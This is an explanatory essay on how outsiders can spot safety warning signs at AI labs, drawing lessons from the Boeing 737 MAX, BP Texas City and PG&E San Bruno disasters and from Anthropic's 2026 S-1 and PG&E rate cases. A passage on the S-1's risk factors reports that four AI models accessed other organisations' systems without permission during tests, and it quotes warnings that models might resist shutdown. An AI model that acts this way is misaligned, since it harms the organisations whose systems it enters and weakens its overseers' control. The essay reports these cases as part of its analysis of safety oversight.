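# How outsiders can detect safety warning signs at AI labs, compared with Boeing, BP and Pacific Gas and Electric

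## What outsiders need in order to see a failure coming

AI labs are the companies, independent or part of a larger firm, that train the most capable AI models. Investors, journalists, researchers, customers and neighbours all have a stake in how safely these labs work, but almost all of them are outsiders, with no privileged access to what happens inside. Outsiders to aircraft makers, oil refiners and gas utilities have long been in the same position. Official investigators have examined several disasters in those industries in detail, so we can ask what someone without inside access could have read before each one.

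Outsiders need to look for warning signs, meaning evidence available before a serious failure that safety was getting worse or that the company was spending too little on it. Most of the material comes from three American cases.

### Boeing, BP and PG&E

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157. In both aircraft, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it a false reading. On 5 January 2024, a door plug (the panel that fills an exit the airline does not need) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Investigators found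 that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated for two years. According to its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), workers restarting a distillation tower after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, while the level indicator showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a 113-foot stack. Neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had connected the stack to a flare, the burner that refineries use to dispose of such releases. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The dead were all contractors working in and around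 temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment at the foot of the stack.

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California, ruptured in a residential area of San Bruno, near San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The federal pipeline regulator's account, *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*, reports that another 51 people were hospitalised. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport and pipeline accidents, traced the rupture to a badly welded piece of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) also lists PG&E's programme for finding weak pipe as part of the probable cause,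 because it had missed the defective piece.

Outsiders had no access at the time to much of the evidence that now looks damning. After the Texas City explosion, CSB staff reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews. They found a 2003 audit that described the condition of the refinery's infrastructure and assets as poor, and a "key risk" for 2005 that read "Texas City kills someone". These were clear warning signs for people inside BP, but a family living near the refinery or a pension fund holding BP shares had no way to read them. Evidence that somebody inside knew therefore doesn't show that an outsider could have known. That depends on which records reached people outside the company and how far they could rely on them.

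### Five properties of a useful record

Records that help outsiders tend to be required by law, independently checked, comparable across firms, produced regularly and open to the public. Few have all five properties, and a record can be strong on one but useless on another.

A record is compelled by law when the company would break a statute or regulation by failing to produce it. For example, a company that wants to list its shares in the United States must normally first file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including the parts it would rather leave out. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a promise on the day the company's shares began trading. He said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its AI systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added,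 as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the pledge gives outsiders no right to see the evidence behind it, and Anthropic can revise it without asking anybody.

Independent checking means that someone who does not answer to the company has tested its record against the facts. In the San Bruno case, PG&E assessed the condition of its own pipes, and the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's regulator, was responsible for reviewing that work but did not detect its inadequacies. The Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* quotes the NTSB's criticism that regulators had placed "blind trust" in the utility. An outsider who knew only that PG&E had a regulator would have been wrongly reassured, so outsiders need to find out whether anyone did the checking.

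Comparable records rest on the same definitions and the same measure of activity, so that a reader can set one company beside another. The injury rate of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, works this way. It is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year, at 2,000 hours per worker:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

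A site with 12 cases in 3 million hours has a rate of 0.8 per 200,000 hours, which a reader can compare with the rate at a site a tenth of its size. Small differences in definition make such comparisons unreliable. OSHA's rate leaves out deaths, but the CSB noted that BP's version included them and counted a death the same as an injury.

Regular records are those published on a schedule, whether or not the news is good. Listed companies in the United States, for example, must publish financial reports every quarter and every year. Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) describes this requirement as giving investors "a look under the hood". Regular records matter because dangerous behavior is often repeated. When CSB investigators examined data from five years of earlier startups at the Texas City unit, they found that most had produced high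 liquid levels in the tower. Anyone who saw the record of only one of those startups could have taken the high level for an isolated problem.

Finally, a record is open to the public when anyone can read it without the company's permission or a lawsuit. After the Texas City explosion, the CSB asked the industry for common indicators of process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases as distinct from everyday injuries to workers. The resulting 2010 standard has four tiers of indicator. Tiers 1 and 2 suit nationwide public reporting, and Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at each plant, according to the CSB's March 2025 digest, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Outsiders therefore get counts of releases that have already happened, but not earlier signals such as overdue inspections and occasions when a safety system had to activate.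 Those signals are kept in the internal tiers because they differ so much from plant to plant that they are hard to compare.

A record can have several of these properties and still concern the wrong hazard. OSHA required employers to keep injury records, and the injury rate was produced every year using a formula that allowed comparison. At Texas City the rate was very low. The CSB found that it gave BP a misleading picture of process safety, because slips and falls have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. The rate would also have reassured an outsider who obtained it and read it correctly. OSHA itself concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and so gave less attention to rare catastrophes.

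### Who owned the AI labs in December 2026

The records that the law requires from an AI lab depend partly on who owns it, and ownership changed a good deal during 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI is publicly traded only as part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which acquired it earlier in the year and then listed on 12 June, as Avcioglu reported in *SpaceX closes 1st trading day up 19%, market cap tops $2.1T* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and Meta's lab is part of Meta, and both parent companies have been publicly traded for well over a decade.

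For three of these labs, the published accounts are those of a parent company with other, often much larger, businesses. SpaceX's filings cover rockets, the Starlink satellite network and AI, so readers can see the lab separately only as far as SpaceX chooses, or accounting rules require it, to break down its business. Anthropic is the exception because it is a listed company whose whole business is an AI lab.

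OpenAI remains private. On 8 June 2026 it announced, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, that it had submitted a draft but had not settled on timing, because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". SEC staff comment on a confidential draft, but the public cannot see it until the company files openly, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference on 4 November that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by UA.News in *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. A general remark about "private AI labs" would have covered both Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026, but only OpenAI by December.

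Outsiders who can read a company's filings may still be unable to change its course. The Tech Portal reported on the day of Anthropic's listing that the company's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders can outvote neither. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which allows exemptions from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. At SpaceX, Musk holds more than 80% of the voting power. A shareholder who spots a warning sign at either company can sell, ask questions or go to the press, but cannot expect to win a vote against the people in control.

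### Listed companies and safety-regulated companies

A company's stock market listing has little to do with whether its safety is publicly supervised. Listing brings a company under securities law, which is meant to give investors the information they need to judge an investment. The SEC can punish a company that misleads investors about safety, but it does not send engineers to test relief valves, and it has no standard for how thick a pipe should be or how a lab should test a model.

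Boeing, BP and PG&E all had listed shares, directly or through a parent, when their disasters happened, but their safety was regulated under laws that also cover private companies. The Federal Aviation Administration inspected Boeing, OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency inspected BP's refinery, and state and federal pipeline regulators inspected PG&E. The refineries of Koch, a private company, fall under the same OSHA rules on process safety as BP's did. California's AI law SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, also applies to both listed and private developers.

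Anthropic's listing therefore changed what outsiders can learn about its finances much more than what they can learn about its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that a group of scientists signed a statement on 18 November, the week of the listing, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A day later, Amodei pledged that safety would come before commercial pressure. Investors debating the share price could consult the financial statements in the S-1, but the listing supplied no inspector's report that either side of the safety debate could cite.

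Government inspectors can also miss a coming failure. OSHA inspected BP's Texas City refinery several times in the years before the 2005 explosion, mostly after deaths at the site, and did not identify the likelihood of a catastrophe. Still, inspections produce citations and reports that financial disclosure does not replace.

### Watching a refinery and watching a lab

Outsiders can learn some things about a company without seeing its documents. A refinery stands in one place for decades, has neighbours, and vents material into the air they breathe. In the years before the Texas City explosion, the unit's stack had eight serious releases of flammable material. The explosion damaged houses three-quarters of a mile away, and 43,000 people were ordered to stay indoors. The refinery had two more serious accidents within months, and neighbours were ordered to shelter each time. A local newspaper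 could have kept a list of such events without BP's help. The fixed site also helps regulators, because an inspector who returns after five years will find much of the same equipment, or something close to it. When Amoco replaced the Texas City stack in 1997, for example, it put up a similar one.

San Bruno is a less encouraging precedent. The NTSB concluded that the flaw in the weld would have been visible to the crew that laid the pipe in 1956. For the next 54 years, the people living above it could see no sign of the flaw. Neighbours of a fixed site get warning only if the hazard sometimes becomes visible before it kills someone.

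An AI lab is more like the pipe than the stack. Its models run in data centres, often ones that belong to other companies. Anybody can measure roughly how much electricity a data centre draws, which indicates how much computing the lab is doing but reveals almost nothing about what a model has learned to do or how it behaves when nobody is checking. Unlike a refinery, a model is a file that staff can copy to another site, and harm from its use may turn up on another continent with no obvious trail back. Labs also replace their models quickly, so a yearly inspection suits them less well than it suits a refinery tower. By the time a yearly report appears, the lab may have already withdrawn the model it describes.

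Outsiders can test an AI model more easily than a refinery. No member of the public can start up a refinery unit to see whether it overflows, but anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to a released model and publish the answers. However, they can do this only after release, and much of the risk comes earlier. A lab may train a model, learn what it can do and use it internally for months before customers hear of it, or it may never release the model at all. During that time, only the lab's own staff and people given access by the lab or by law can test it.

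## Audited accounts

An AI lab pays for chips and staff long before it releases a model, so its spending is one of the few things outsiders can track before then. The most dependable record of that spending is the company's audited accounts, the financial statements that an independent accounting firm has checked under published rules. Outsiders might read them for signs that the company is short of money and tempted to skimp on safety, or that it has already started to.

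### How a company makes its accounts

Companies listed in the United States usually prepare their financial statements under the rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards the SEC recognises. The rules determine, for example, when a sale counts as revenue and whether a cost reduces profit this year or over several years. An outside auditor tests a sample of transactions and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair in all material respects. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Auditors often start with a rough threshold such as 5% of pre-tax profit, or $500 million for a company earning $10 billion before tax.

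A plant manager could cut maintenance by tens of millions of dollars without coming near that threshold. The cut wouldn't be an accounting error anyway. The auditor checks that the company recorded its spending correctly, and has no duty to ask whether it spent enough.

The annual report contains the audited financial statements. The auditor only reviews the quarterly statements, mostly by asking questions and comparing figures. Companies must also describe the material risks to their business, but the auditor's opinion does not cover that description.

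Investors who buy shares under an S-1 that contains a material misstatement can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, but for later reports they generally have to show intent or recklessness. The SEC can also bring its own case. In September 2022, nearly four years after the Lion Air crash, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. The threat of such penalties may make a company's next report more accurate, but the penalties come too late to serve as a warning.

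### Boeing's aircraft and BP's refineries

Boeing's annual report for 2018, the year of the Lion Air crash, showed that the company spent about $3.3 billion on research and development and about $9 billion on buying back its own shares. A sceptical reader could fairly have questioned those priorities. But the research figure covered airliners, military aircraft and satellites, and was broken down only by main division. The report gave no engineering hours for the 737 MAX or for MCAS, the flight-control program involved in both MAX crashes.

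The accounts were more informative about production. Boeing uses programme accounting, which spreads the cost of building a type of aircraft over all the aircraft of that type it expects to sell. Suppose it expects to build 1,000 aircraft for $80 billion, or $80 million each. If an early one costs $110 million, Boeing charges $80 million against the sale and carries the other $30 million on its balance sheet as a deferred production cost. Later aircraft that cost less than the average reduce this balance. If Boeing concludes that they will never eliminate it, the company must record the loss at once.

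At the end of 2018, the deferred balance for the 787, a larger airliner, was about $23 billion. An outsider could infer from this that the early 787s had cost far more than the average, and that Boeing needed to build many later ones cheaply to recover the money. The balance was evidence of pressure on the 787 factory, but it did not cover the 737 MAX, the model that crashed. Boeing pooled the MAX with older 737s in a single programme, so even the MAX's production costs did not appear separately.

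BP's reports had the same limitation. In 2004 it made capital investments of about $14 billion, excluding acquisitions, and earned a profit of more than $15 billion. It reported on Texas City, one of five refineries it ran in the United States, together with its other refineries at home and abroad and its filling stations. After merging with Amoco at the end of 1998, BP also promised investors savings of $2 billion a year. Outsiders therefore knew roughly how much BP was cutting costs, but not where it was making the cuts.

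The CSB learned where BP had cut costs by reading its internal documents after the explosion. BP had aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the Texas City refinery was in disrepair. To a shareholder, this cost-cutting looked like good management. Costs fall whether a company finds a cheaper way to do maintenance or stops doing it, and company-wide accounts do not show which happened. Accounts for a single plant would have been more useful, but BP did not have to publish any.

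### Leaks, run rates and other companies' filings

Until 2026, outsiders had even less financial information about Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither company published accounts. Investors and journalists pieced together figures from other sources. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record* drew on funding announcements, investor materials that had reached the press, and a competitor's S-1, apparently SpaceX's, which disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. Augment held a position in Anthropic, so it was not neutral, but it warned that none of the material was audited.

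The leaked numbers were fairly accurate. Augment cited a reported projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic later reported $11.56 billion and $974 million. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) said that Anthropic spent $2.8 billion more than it took in during 2024. The company later reported a net loss of $8.3 billion for that year, but $5.4 billion of it was an accounting revaluation (explained below), which leaves $2.9 billion. Leaks like these gave outsiders a reasonable idea of the headline figures, but little idea of what the company had promised to pay in future.

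Anthropic also occasionally announced its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The company multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). A company with $1 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $200 million in monthly subscriptions would have a run rate of $15.4 billion, even if it had earned a small fraction of that over the previous year.

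An anonymous source told CNBC that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annualised $1 billion in December 2024, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*. Yet the growth rate that Anthropic later reported for 2025 implies revenue of about $390 million for 2024. The annualised figure was not false, but a reader who mistook it for 2024 revenue would have overestimated the year's total by a factor of more than two.

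Filings by investors were more reliable, because those companies had their own auditors and were liable for what they filed. Microsoft held a large stake in OpenAI and had to include its share of OpenAI's losses in its own results. Microsoft said this reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Its stake was about 27% after OpenAI reorganised that October, and dividing $3.1 billion by 27% suggests that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in the quarter. This estimate is rough, because Microsoft's share was larger during the quarter and the $3.1 billion was after tax. It also doesn't show what OpenAI spent the money on.

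Anthropic has an even longer paper trail. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings naming the company in the SEC's public database between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Some may mention it only in passing, but others could be useful, like the competitor's S-1 that Augment used.

### Anthropic's first-half loss

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026, 24 days before its shares began trading. On its cover, the company warned that the information was incomplete and might change, and that the SEC had not judged its accuracy. The newest full results were for the first half of 2026, and part-year figures normally get an auditor's review rather than a full audit.

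Revenue for the half-year was $16,286 million and the net loss was $80,748 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). A company that loses five times its revenue in six months sounds desperate, and desperate companies may well economise on safety. But $72,388 million of the loss was a non-cash revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss, which measures the cost of running the business against its revenue, was only $693 million. In millions of dollars:

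80,748 − 72,388 = 8,360 (net loss without the revaluation)

8,360 − 693 = 7,667 (other items outside operations)

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 on terms that fix the number of shares, and the shares triple in value, the right to convert may be worth about $300. Anthropic must then record a larger liability and a loss of about $200, even though it has paid out no money. Existing shareholders do bear a cost because they will own a smaller part of the company once the investor converts. But the loss grows as investors become more optimistic about Anthropic, so it is a poor measure of whether the company can pay its bills.

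On 2 November, Anthropic filed an amended S-1 that included its results for July to September. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) presents them alongside the second-quarter results. Subtracting the second-quarter results from the half-year results gives those for the first quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $14.4 billion |
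| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $66.3 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |

The second quarter had the biggest net loss and the only operating profit. In the third quarter, the net loss fell by almost two-thirds, but Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this change mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. Anyone using the net loss to track financial pressure would have thought the pressure was easing when it had increased somewhat.

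### Cash against commitments

At the end of June, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The total, $131.7 billion, equaled 93% of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. A close reading of the filing in the newsletter thezvi put its cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion.

In October, Anthropic's table of contractual obligations was blank, as it had been in the original confidential draft and five confidential amendments. Journalists added up the individual deals and reached totals of up to $807 billion. The November amendment put purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly seven times Anthropic's cash. That total left out arrangements without fixed amounts, under which the company expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion. Outsiders had 17 days to examine the completed table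 before trading began.

The total is a poor measure of immediate pressure because the payments run to 2045. It is better to compare the cash with the payments due within 12 months. The breakdown IBTimes UK reported splits the total at the end of 2030, which is too coarse for that comparison, but the separate contracts allow a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) spread the largest deals over their terms and calculated that five of them would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything.

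Anthropic's cash and investments at the end of June would have covered about 15 months of that bill with no revenue. Actual payments over the first 12 months should be lower, since much of the capacity has yet to arrive, but the estimate leaves out salaries, smaller contracts and short-term computing. One of the biggest items is a contract with SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, which will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Without that contract, the annual bill falls to about $66 billion, close to four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

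The accounts contain little evidence that Anthropic was about to run short of money in late 2026. The danger comes later, because the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Amodei has said that if growth came a year later than he had planned for, "then you go bankrupt", as the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reported. If growth slows, Anthropic will still owe most of the money for chips, and the costs it can cut quickly will be those without long contracts, which could include safety staff.

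### Which line contains safety

An outsider would then want to see whether safety spending was falling, but the cost lines in the S-1 don't show this. Tom's Hardware describes three main costs, none of them specific to safety: the cost of revenue, which is the expense of running Claude for paying customers; research and development; and sales and marketing. The headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how many people work on safety.

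Most safety spending is probably recorded under research and development, along with the cost of training new models. Safety researchers' salaries and the computing they use would normally belong there. Some other safety costs may be recorded elsewhere. Software that screens customers' requests runs alongside the model, so its cost could reasonably count as part of the cost of serving customers.

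Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year were about $17.0 billion. Of this, $2.4 billion went to serving customers and $3.2 billion to sales, marketing and partners, leaving about $11.4 billion for research, development and administration. Suppose that safety research had accounted for $400 million of that $11.4 billion and Anthropic cut it in half. The saving would be less than 2%, which no reader of the accounts would notice when research and development costs had risen about fivefold in a year. BP's investors had the same difficulty with maintenance spending at Texas City.

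Computing is even harder to follow. Anthropic runs it as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion computing bill went on training, research and internal use, but that includes both safety tests and the training of more powerful models.

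Computing seems to have been scarcer than cash. Anthropic said that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had. A safety team there might have an ample budget and still wait for chips because another team wants them for training or the company could use them to serve paying customers. Accounts measure costs in dollars, so they would not show such a shortage even if they listed safety spending separately. A more useful disclosure would give the share of computing that goes to safety work, defined the same way each year.

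One figure in the filing shows what enforcing a safety rule could cost. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of $33.24 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would cost it money. The estimate mixes dangerous uses with ordinary breaches of contract, and it depends on how many offenders Anthropic catches, so a fall could mean better behaviour or weaker detection. Outsiders could still ask for the figure again next year.

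### Incidents and delays among the risk factors

Outsiders could learn more about safety from the written risk factors than from the financial statements. The risk factors take up 94 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Much of the text describes things that could happen, such as Anthropic's warnings that its models might "resist shutdown" and that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Warnings this general help protect a company from lawsuits, and they would read much the same whether its safety work was improving or deteriorating.

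Other passages reported past events. Four Anthropic models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and the company had then suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises. It had separately delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month while it improved protections against theft of its technology. It also disclosed that in October the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about consumer protection, privacy and the safety of its products.

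The disclosure about the delay is the most useful one for an outsider looking for warning signs. It shows that Anthropic found its protections inadequate and, at least once, accepted a commercial cost for the sake of security. A reader can't tell from it how often the company considered a delay and decided against one. The auditor's opinion doesn't cover this part of the document, so outsiders must rely on the company's account and the threat of liability if it is misleading.

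Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus for the public. This is a fair objection to the purpose of an S-1, which is written for investors. A dangerous model counts as a risk if it might lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, but the company could lawfully leave out harm to outsiders that was unlikely to cost it anything. thezvi complains instead that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If so, the listing gave Anthropic a reason to be less frank about safety in the same document that made its finances public.

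### xAI inside SpaceX, and OpenAI

Outsiders can learn less about the AI lab from SpaceX's accounts than from Anthropic's. American accounting rules require a listed company to report revenue, profit and significant expenses for each segment, a part of the business whose results top management reviews separately. But a segment can include much more than a lab. xAI already owned the social network X when SpaceX acquired xAI, and SpaceXAI rents out chips as well as developing the Grok models. Figures for SpaceX's AI business as a whole would therefore combine model development with advertising and data-centre rental.

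SpaceX's contract with Anthropic would bring SpaceX about $37 billion a year at full delivery. An outsider who saw SpaceX's AI revenue rise might take it as a sign that Grok was doing well, when the money was coming from a rival lab. Spending on safety would be even harder to find at xAI than at Anthropic. SpaceX's S-1 was still useful to people watching Anthropic, because it apparently disclosed the contract months before Anthropic's own filing became public.

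OpenAI still had not published its accounts in December 2026. Its investors may see its financial statements, and SEC staff have its draft S-1, but the public has had to rely on leaks and on disclosures by companies such as Microsoft. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) reported that OpenAI was forecasting operating losses of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of its projected revenue, and had $1.4 trillion of computing commitments. Those figures date from a year earlier, and outsiders cannot check how many of the commitments are binding.

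The leaked figures about Anthropic were close to those it later filed, so the ones about OpenAI may be close too. But outsiders still lack more important information: how much cash OpenAI has against the payments due in the next 12 months, and which contracts it could cancel if revenue fell short. OpenAI also hasn't had to publish risk factors, so if it listed incidents and delayed training runs in its draft, as Anthropic did, only the SEC's staff and OpenAI's advisers have read about them.

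## Rate cases: safety money approved and safety money spent

BP's investors could see what the company spent in total, but not what it spent on maintaining Texas City. Customers of a California gas utility can get closer to that level of detail. They can't switch to another company's pipes if the price doubles, so the state decides what the utility may charge. To get its prices approved, the utility must explain what work it plans to do, including safety work, and what that work will cost. It does this in a public proceeding called a rate case.

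### How a rate case works

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) holds a general rate case for each large utility every four years. The cycle was three years until 2020, when the CPUC's *Decision Modifying the Commission's Rate Case Plan for Energy Utilities* took effect.

The utility first forecasts its costs, which often takes more than a year, according to the CPUC (2025). It files the forecast as sworn testimony, with workpapers that contain the calculations and lists of projects. The forecast gives a full budget for the first year, and the CPUC adjusts that budget for inflation and other factors to cover the next three.

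Other parties, called intervenors, then challenge the forecast. They include consumer groups, local governments and environmental organisations, and more than 20 may take part in a large case. Intervenors can demand documents from the utility, call their own experts and cross-examine its witnesses. More than 30 CPUC staff also work on each case and send the utility their own questions. About 18 months after the filing, the commissioners vote on a decision that sets the total revenue the utility may collect from customers. The costs they accept in reaching that total are the authorised spending.

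The utility then collects the money whether or not it does the work. Suppose the CPUC authorises $100 million a year for maintenance and the utility spends $90 million. Customers' bills stay the same, so the utility keeps the other $10 million, before tax, each year until the next case. If it spends $110 million, its shareholders normally bear the extra cost. The utility therefore gains as much from skipping maintenance as from doing it more cheaply. When it submits its next forecast, intervenors can ask whether it skipped work or did the work for less.

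Unlike ordinary financial accounts, a rate case can give outsiders the company's own description of planned safety work, its price and the year it is due. They can then compare the plan with what the company did.

### Line 132 before the explosion

PG&E's high-pressure gas transmission pipelines had a separate rate case. In its 2007 request, PG&E asked for about $5 million to replace a section of Line 132, which runs from Milpitas to San Francisco and later ruptured in San Bruno. According to Energy Pipeline News (2010), regulators approved the money in 2007, but PG&E did not do the work in 2009 as planned. In 2010 it asked for another $5 million to do the same job by 2013.

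Both requests were in PG&E's filings with the CPUC. Anyone who compared them before the explosion could have found that PG&E had obtained money for a safety project, put the project off and asked for the money again. NBC Bay Area's *PG&E Under Fire Over Unfixed Lines* reports that PG&E's documents described the risk of failure at that location as unacceptably high.

The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a San Francisco consumer group that monitors utilities' rate cases, released the papers after the explosion. Its executive director, Mark Toney, said, "There's no excuse for deferring maintenance of potentially compromised pipelines." TURN could make the point within days, without a subpoena or a source inside PG&E, because the papers already existed.

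However, the $5 million was for a different part of the pipeline from the one that exploded. *PG&E Got $5M to Fix Pipe, But Never Did* (Johnson, 2010), a summary of a San Francisco Chronicle story, could easily have led readers to conclude that the money would have prevented the disaster. The planned work was on a 1.5-mile section in South San Francisco, which was 62 years old in 2010. Wetzell (2015), the judge in the CPUC's investigation, wrote in *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Alleged Violations* that the pipe that ruptured dated from 1956 and lay in San Bruno's Crestmoor neighbourhood. Finishing the 2009 project on time would not have removed the defective weld.

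The repeated request was therefore a warning sign about how PG&E managed the pipeline, but it did not show where the pipeline would fail. Outsiders also could not look up where PG&E thought the greatest dangers were. Its filings repeatedly mentioned a list of its 100 highest-priority pipeline projects, but PG&E had not given the list to the CPUC, which demanded it a week after the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

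### PG&E's explanation

In December 2010, Gurbux Kahlon, who managed the CPUC's branch for rate regulation, asked PG&E what it had spent the $5 million on. Marre replied for PG&E in *RE: Line 132* (2010) that an engineer had reassessed the section in early 2008 by studying the results of a corrosion survey, driving the route and consulting colleagues. Digging had caused a leak in 2001, but the engineer did not think this risk justified replacing the pipe immediately. Corrosion had caused no leaks there, and PG&E planned another survey that year or the next.

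Between 2006 and 2009, PG&E did not carry out 33 capital projects for which it had forecast $126 million, but it spent $178 million on 48 projects that it had not forecast, according to *L132 Expenditures in last GT&S Rate Case* (Cherry and Horner, 2010), an internal summary that PG&E forwarded to the head of the CPUC. The unforecast projects included replacing two stretches of another pipeline, because people had built homes nearby and federal rules required the change, and moving a pipe that winter storms had exposed beneath a creek.

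These are good reasons to depart from a plan, and a utility that could not move money would have had to leave the exposed pipe where it was. But PG&E could not identify which of the 48 projects had replaced the work on Line 132. Kahlon had also asked whether the company compared the likely consequences of dropping a planned project with those of not doing an unplanned one. Marre justified the individual decisions but did not describe such a comparison.

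Outsiders could not have read this explanation or the full lists of dropped and added projects before the explosion. Even the CPUC was still asking PG&E for those lists three months later.

### The Overland audit

The CPUC's safety division then commissioned Overland Consulting, a Kansas firm specialising in utilities, to compare what PG&E had spent on gas transmission with what its prices had allowed for. Overland finished its report on 30 December 2011. *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster 2012), by Overland's project manager, defends the report's findings and corrects some of its figures.

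For each year from 1997 to 2010, Overland's audit worked out how much the CPUC had authorised for operating and maintaining the gas transmission and storage system, and how much for capital projects. It then compared these amounts with what PG&E had spent. It left out costs such as sales and general administration because they were little help in judging whether PG&E was spending enough on safety.

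The authorised amounts were not always easy to find. A settlement set prices in the early years, and Overland had to build a model to infer the capital spending behind the settlement. This is why Overland's authorised capital figure is exactly $75.2 million in every year from 1997 to 2002.

After the corrections, Overland calculated that PG&E had spent $981 million on operations and maintenance, about 4% less than the $1,021 million authorised. Overland put capital spending at $1,616 million, about 7% less than the $1,733 million authorised. PG&E's expert witness, Matthew O'Loughlin, disputed both results.

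| Measure | Overland, revised | PG&E's witness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating and maintenance spending, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Revenue beyond what PG&E needed to earn its authorised return, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $479.5 million |
| Average return on equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |

O'Loughlin's figure for PG&E's ordinary operating spending in 2010 included $22 million that the company spent responding to the San Bruno explosion. Without that $22 million, the $19 million of overspending he calculated becomes about $3 million of underspending.

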